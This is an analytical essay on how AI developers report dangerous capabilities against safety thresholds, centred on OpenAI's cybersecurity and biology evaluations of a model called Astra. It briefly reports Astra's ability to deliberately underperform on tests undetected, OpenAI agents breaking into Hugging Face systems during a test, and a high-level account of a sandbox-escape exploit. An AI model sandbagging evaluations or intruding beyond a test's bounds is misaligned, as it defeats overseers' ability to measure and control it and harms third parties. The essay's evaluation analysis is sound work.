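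Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of some benefit. Because they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

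They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The language model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps. As with AISI's unfinished attacks, counting steps showed a difference that was missing from the final results, but the extra progress did not clearly lead more people to finish.

The trial doesn't show what other people or newer models could do. Participants varied greatly in how much they used the language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. The researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. They also made the work easier than it would be outside the trial, for example by supplying the equipment and materials.

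When few people reach an endpoint, a trial can reliably detect only large relative increases. With about 76 people in each group and the same kind of statistical test, a trial has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a tripling from 6.6% to 20%. If half the internet group had reached the endpoint, a trial of the same size would have had the same chance of detecting a rise of about 1.4 times, from 50% to 69%. An easier endpoint would therefore have made the trial much more sensitive to relative increases, but it would also have been further from the harm the researchers were worried about.

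## How developers and public institutes state capabilities against safety thresholds

A developer that has tested a model for a dangerous capability can report that the model has shown it, that the tests haven't ruled it out, or that the model lacks it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, makes all three kinds of statement. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity after testers saw it break into well-protected software. As a precaution, it treated Astra as High in biology and chemistry. It judged Astra to be below High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

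A developer's claim that a model has shown a capability may be wrong if the success was not genuine or the task was easier than the threshold requires. "Not ruled out" describes the evidence as much as the model, so a developer that had tested nothing could truthfully say it about any capability. A claim of absence is the hardest to support. OpenAI accepts in the card that its results are only a lower bound, since more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could reveal more capability.

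Public institutes can often limit their reports to what they observed. AISI could report how often Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack and leave the decision about releasing the model to Anthropic. Because the developer makes that decision, it has to say which safeguards such a result calls for.

### What the frameworks require

The three developers each have a policy that defines danger thresholds and ties safeguards to them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy.

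| Developer | Danger thresholds | What they trigger | What sits below them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Critical: could open unprecedented new ones | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Cut scores on individual tests, which OpenAI calls indicative thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels: the least a model would need to cause severe harm by a given route | A written safety case that an internal body must accept before release, and a recommended level of security | Alert thresholds, and Tracked Capability Levels for lesser harms |
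| Anthropic | CB-1 and CB-2: known and novel chemical or biological weapons. A further threshold covers automated AI research | Safeguards matched to the risk, such as blocking some biology tasks | CB-1 gives some warning of CB-2 |

Google DeepMind has the most explicit early warning. In its first framework, the company promised to test models often enough to have notice before one reached a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2024). It now sets an alert threshold at the point where a model might reach that level before its next full assessment. When a model passes this threshold, staff judge how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. If they decide it is still far away, they may move the alert threshold. This is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but it means an alert commits the company to an assessment, not to any particular safeguard.

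Two of Google DeepMind's levels are difficult to test for in advance. A model reaches the first level for accelerating AI research when people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. No test before release can detect this, because the level is defined by something that has already happened. The company says it may use information about its own progress instead.

The other is a tracked level for stealth and awareness of surroundings. A model reaches it when Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. Whether a model is at this level therefore depends partly on how good the tests are, and the same model could fall back below the level after a better test.

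A developer's response when a model crosses a threshold can also depend on competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind likewise considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. In terms of the cost rule, a release does less additional harm if attackers already have an equivalent model. But if every developer reasons this way, the least cautious developer's releases determine what the others consider acceptable to release.

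When a model crosses a threshold, developers have often restricted who can use the capability rather than removing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable 5.1, the general version, has extra safeguards that prevent some work in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI initially let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

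### How Astra's cybersecurity verdict changed

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

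An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a hardened system is one with extra defences. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It cited experts' assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days, but named no test and gave no score. OpenAI also paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary.

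OpenAI announced the firm verdict on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), after gathering more evidence. One result was a perfect score on ExploitBench. This test gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and awards credit for each step towards a working exploit.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence than it appears. The model scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort, so the test had reached its ceiling. It may also have remembered some answers. On one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead.

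OpenAI built a test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two zero-days during the test.

The most direct evidence came from long attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (AI agents that share the work). The experts supervised for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain malicious code.

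The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

By September, OpenAI could make a rule-in claim, because its testers had working exploits. It is less clear that they had enough, since the first condition requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems and OpenAI describes two such attacks in detail.

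Irregular also tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, and its successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. By the formula for repeated failures, zero out of seven is compatible with a success rate of up to 35% on such challenges, so it doesn't show that Astra can't solve them.

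The two sets of results may differ because Irregular and OpenAI used different elicitation. Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave it web access and many subagents. They may also have meant different things by "hardened".

OpenAI's summary of the verdict is slightly easier to satisfy than its definition. The summary replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", and "hardened real-world critical systems" with "well-protected systems". The experts did intervene once, by sending Astra back to attack the public version of the browser. The intervention was small, and the verdict may well be right, but a strict reader of the definition could accept every result and still say that OpenAI hadn't shown the threshold had been crossed.

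### Why precaution has lasted longer in biology

OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion about Astra's cybersecurity capabilities, but precautionary classifications in biology have lasted more than a year. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them. In June, OpenAI described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High level in biology. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent as High but said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

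Astra's classification is still precautionary. OpenAI's High level in biology concerns giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Four tests are relevant to this level, and OpenAI based most of their cutoff scores on the 80th-percentile score in a group of experts.

| Test | Cut score | Astra, refusals counted as failures | Astra, refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
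| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (published laboratory methods) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished laboratory methods) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a model that declines to answer may know the answer. This choice decides the result of the third test. The scores imply that Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused about 16. Leaving the refusals out would give a score of about 86%, still above the cut. Counting them as failures would treat refusals that result from safety training as a lack of knowledge.

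With refusals counted as successes, Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High. The cut scores are uncertain. OpenAI set the TroubleshootingBench cut score using 12 experts, so it depends on the score of roughly the third or fourth best. All four tests also measure whether the model can answer experts' questions, while the danger threshold concerns what a novice could do with the model's help.

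Precaution lasts longer in biology because proof is harder to obtain. Testers can run an exploit in a laboratory, see whether it works and report the flaw to the software's makers. They can't let novices try to make a biological weapon, so they have to use safer substitutes. The trial by Hong and colleagues left open whether language models helped novices, hindered them or made no difference. OpenAI says that further laboratory trials may change its conclusion about Astra. The precaution would be easier to judge if OpenAI also said what result would end it.

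### When a model passes the tests meant to rule a capability out

A test can rule out a capability only while models fail it. Suppose the danger threshold is 40 and the hardest available test has a detection threshold of 25. A model that clearly fails the test is below the danger threshold, but one that passes could be at 26 or at 60, and an evaluator can't determine which from the test.

Developers call a test saturated when it can no longer distinguish strong models. A test can no longer rule out a capability once models pass the threshold score, which may be well below 100%. OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation and is considering retiring it, although Astra scored only 48% when refusals were counted as failures.

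One solution is to use harder tests. In cybersecurity, OpenAI dropped its tests for the High level because they were saturated, and adopted its tests for the Critical level instead. In biology, it has introduced new tests for the Critical level, which covers models that can help an expert create a novel threat or can complete the whole engineering process without people.

Astra scored below the cutoff on all four biology tests that OpenAI now uses for the Critical level. On one, it predicted how well altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.53 with laboratory results, below the cutoff of 0.60. On another, about which coronaviruses could enter which animals' cells, a version of Astra not trained to refuse scored 0.45, below the cutoff of 0.75.

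These results support OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is below the Critical threshold only if the tests reflect how dangerous the model is. OpenAI admits that the cutoffs were difficult to set, and for three of the tests it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests are also proxies, so a model that is poor at predicting how a particular protein behaves might still help someone design a pathogen.

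A model may fail a test for reasons other than a lack of ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection in adversarial settings, mostly ones in which testers had told it to evade monitoring. This isn't evidence that Astra did so on the biology tests, but it weakens every finding that a capability is absent. It doesn't weaken the evidence from working exploits, because a model can't fake an exploit that runs.

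OpenAI's self-improvement tests have less headroom. Astra solved 78% (32 of 41) of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's own research, which OpenAI says is below its threshold for High. If the bugs are a fair sample, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 62% to 89%. A threshold of 85%, for example, would fall inside that interval.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 included tests of AI research and a survey of Anthropic's staff. According to a summary by the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, quoted by wunan on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic reported that all of the tests were already close to saturation and that heavy users estimated a median twofold speed-up in their work. Wijk suspected that the staff were overestimating the speed-up, but thought that Anthropic had provided very little evidence against a dramatic acceleration of AI research.

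Anthropic then claimed that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated by then. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff members.

A survey has no ceiling, and the 16 respondents knew the work better than an outsider would. But they were colleagues who used the same tools and talked to one another, so their answers were not 16 independent opinions. They also worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

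Anthropic assessed several later models by comparing them with other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model didn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 made a similar argument, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5.

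If a new model is weaker than an old one, and the old one is below the danger threshold, then the new one is too. This argument depends only on the order of the models, so the units of measurement don't matter. But the new model must be weaker at the dangerous skill itself, which a lower general ranking doesn't guarantee. Astra is stronger than Sol overall, yet it scored 61.6% on one biology test run by SecureBio, a non-profit, where Sol scored 67.6%. Saturated tests can't establish the order either, since both models would get the maximum score.

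When a developer releases its most capable model so far, it has no stronger model to compare it with, so it must judge that model another way. Any mistake in that verdict then carries over to every later verdict that relies on comparison with that model.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September 2026, treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not, and finds no sustained twofold speed-up of the company's research. The last finding can be true even if many researchers work twice as fast at some tasks. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of k, the whole speeds up by

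1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If half the work goes twice as fast, research as a whole goes only 1.33 times as fast. If AI triples the speed of the tasks it helps with, those tasks must make up three-quarters of the work for the overall pace to double. Neither a high score on a programming test nor a researcher's impression of a productive week is enough to determine that share. To find the overall speed-up, Anthropic would have to measure the pace of its research over time and estimate what it would have been without the model.

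### The case for acting before proof

When missing a capability would be much worse than raising a false alarm, developers have a reason to set a low probability threshold for acting, and so to act on weak evidence. "Cannot rule out" may be a reasonable way to say that the probability of a capability is above that threshold.

Developers also have a practical reason not to wait for proof, because testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra wasn't involved, but a developer that isolates its test environments only after it has proof must gather that proof without adequate protection. OpenAI's controls of 7 August therefore made sense whatever the later tests showed.

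Critics can answer that false alarms do harm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and stop long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Unnecessary limits would most hurt defenders who need to find flaws before attackers do. A company might also find it convenient to announce that its model could be dangerously powerful.

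This objection is a good reason to make precautions temporary and match them to the evidence, but a weaker reason to delay them. Pausing some internal work for a few weeks is a much smaller burden than restricting a product for years, so it needs less evidence. For the longer restriction, a developer should say which further test would settle the matter and when it expects a result.

### Whether vague thresholds leave the verdict to the developer

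A different complaint is that the frameworks leave too much undecided. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment. It raises particular concerns about the cybersecurity thresholds and points out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that policy, welcomes the new tracked levels but objects that the policy still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind itself says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

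A developer can also change a threshold's wording. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by a service that tracks companies' policies, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. It now requires a model to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet. A model could help a team of experts a great deal without being able to replace a world-leading specialist, so the same test results could meet the old threshold but not the new one.

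The developers' best reply is that nobody knows enough to write precise thresholds. A rule that named a benchmark and a score would have failed in cybersecurity, where Astra scored 100% on a test whose answers it may have memorized. General definitions let experts use evidence nobody had foreseen, such as a working attack on a browser. OpenAI's record gives this reply some support, because the company applied the Critical level to its own model, delayed parts of the model's development, and worked out the safeguards that critics had found missing.

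That reply explains why judgement is necessary, but not why the developer alone should exercise it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agrees with Anthropic's decision about how to release that model, but thinks the process behind it is breaking down. A developer can reach the right verdict without publishing enough evidence for others to reach it too. Outside testers such as Irregular can supply some of the missing evidence if they can publish results the developer would prefer not to emphasise. Irregular's failure to break any fully hardened target may have been one such result.

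### What a checkable claim would state

An outsider can check a claim about a threshold if the developer states the danger threshold, the test's detection threshold, the uncertainty interval, the elicitation, and the evidence that links the test to harm. OpenAI's claim that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity includes some of these.

| Element | What OpenAI provides | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
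| Danger threshold | Two written conditions | How many systems count as "many", and which defences count as "hardened" |
| Detection threshold | Scores for Astra and Sol on several benchmarks | Results for weaker models on the same long attacks |
| Uncertainty interval | The hours that Astra took to succeed | The number of systems and attempts, including failures |
| Elicitation | The software, tools, reasoning effort, number of subagents and limits on human help | The number of tokens, and the effect of changing the setup |
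| Link to harm | Scenarios involving self-spreading attacks, infrastructure and banks | Evidence on how much of each scenario the exploits make possible |

The uncertainty interval matters most here because "many" is a claim about how widely Astra succeeds. OpenAI says it tested hardened software "including" a browser and an operating-system kernel, so there may have been other targets. If there were only two targets and Astra broke into both, the one-sided 95% lower limit on its success rate across similar systems would be about 22%. If there were ten and it broke into two, the 95% interval would run from about 3% to 56%. Either result would prove that Astra can build such exploits, but it would still be unclear how many systems are at risk.

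Causing harm also takes more than a working exploit. Astra's attack on the operating system started from an ordinary user's account, so a real attacker would first have to gain access to one. The browser attack comes closer to a complete intrusion, because the victim only has to open a file. A test that combined the two attacks on an actively defended network would be closer still to the scenarios OpenAI fears.

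OpenAI could make its claim much easier to check by publishing how many hardened systems Astra attacked, how many it broke into, how many attempts it needed, how Sol did under the same conditions, and how many successes OpenAI counts as "many". It could do this without naming the software or describing the exploits.
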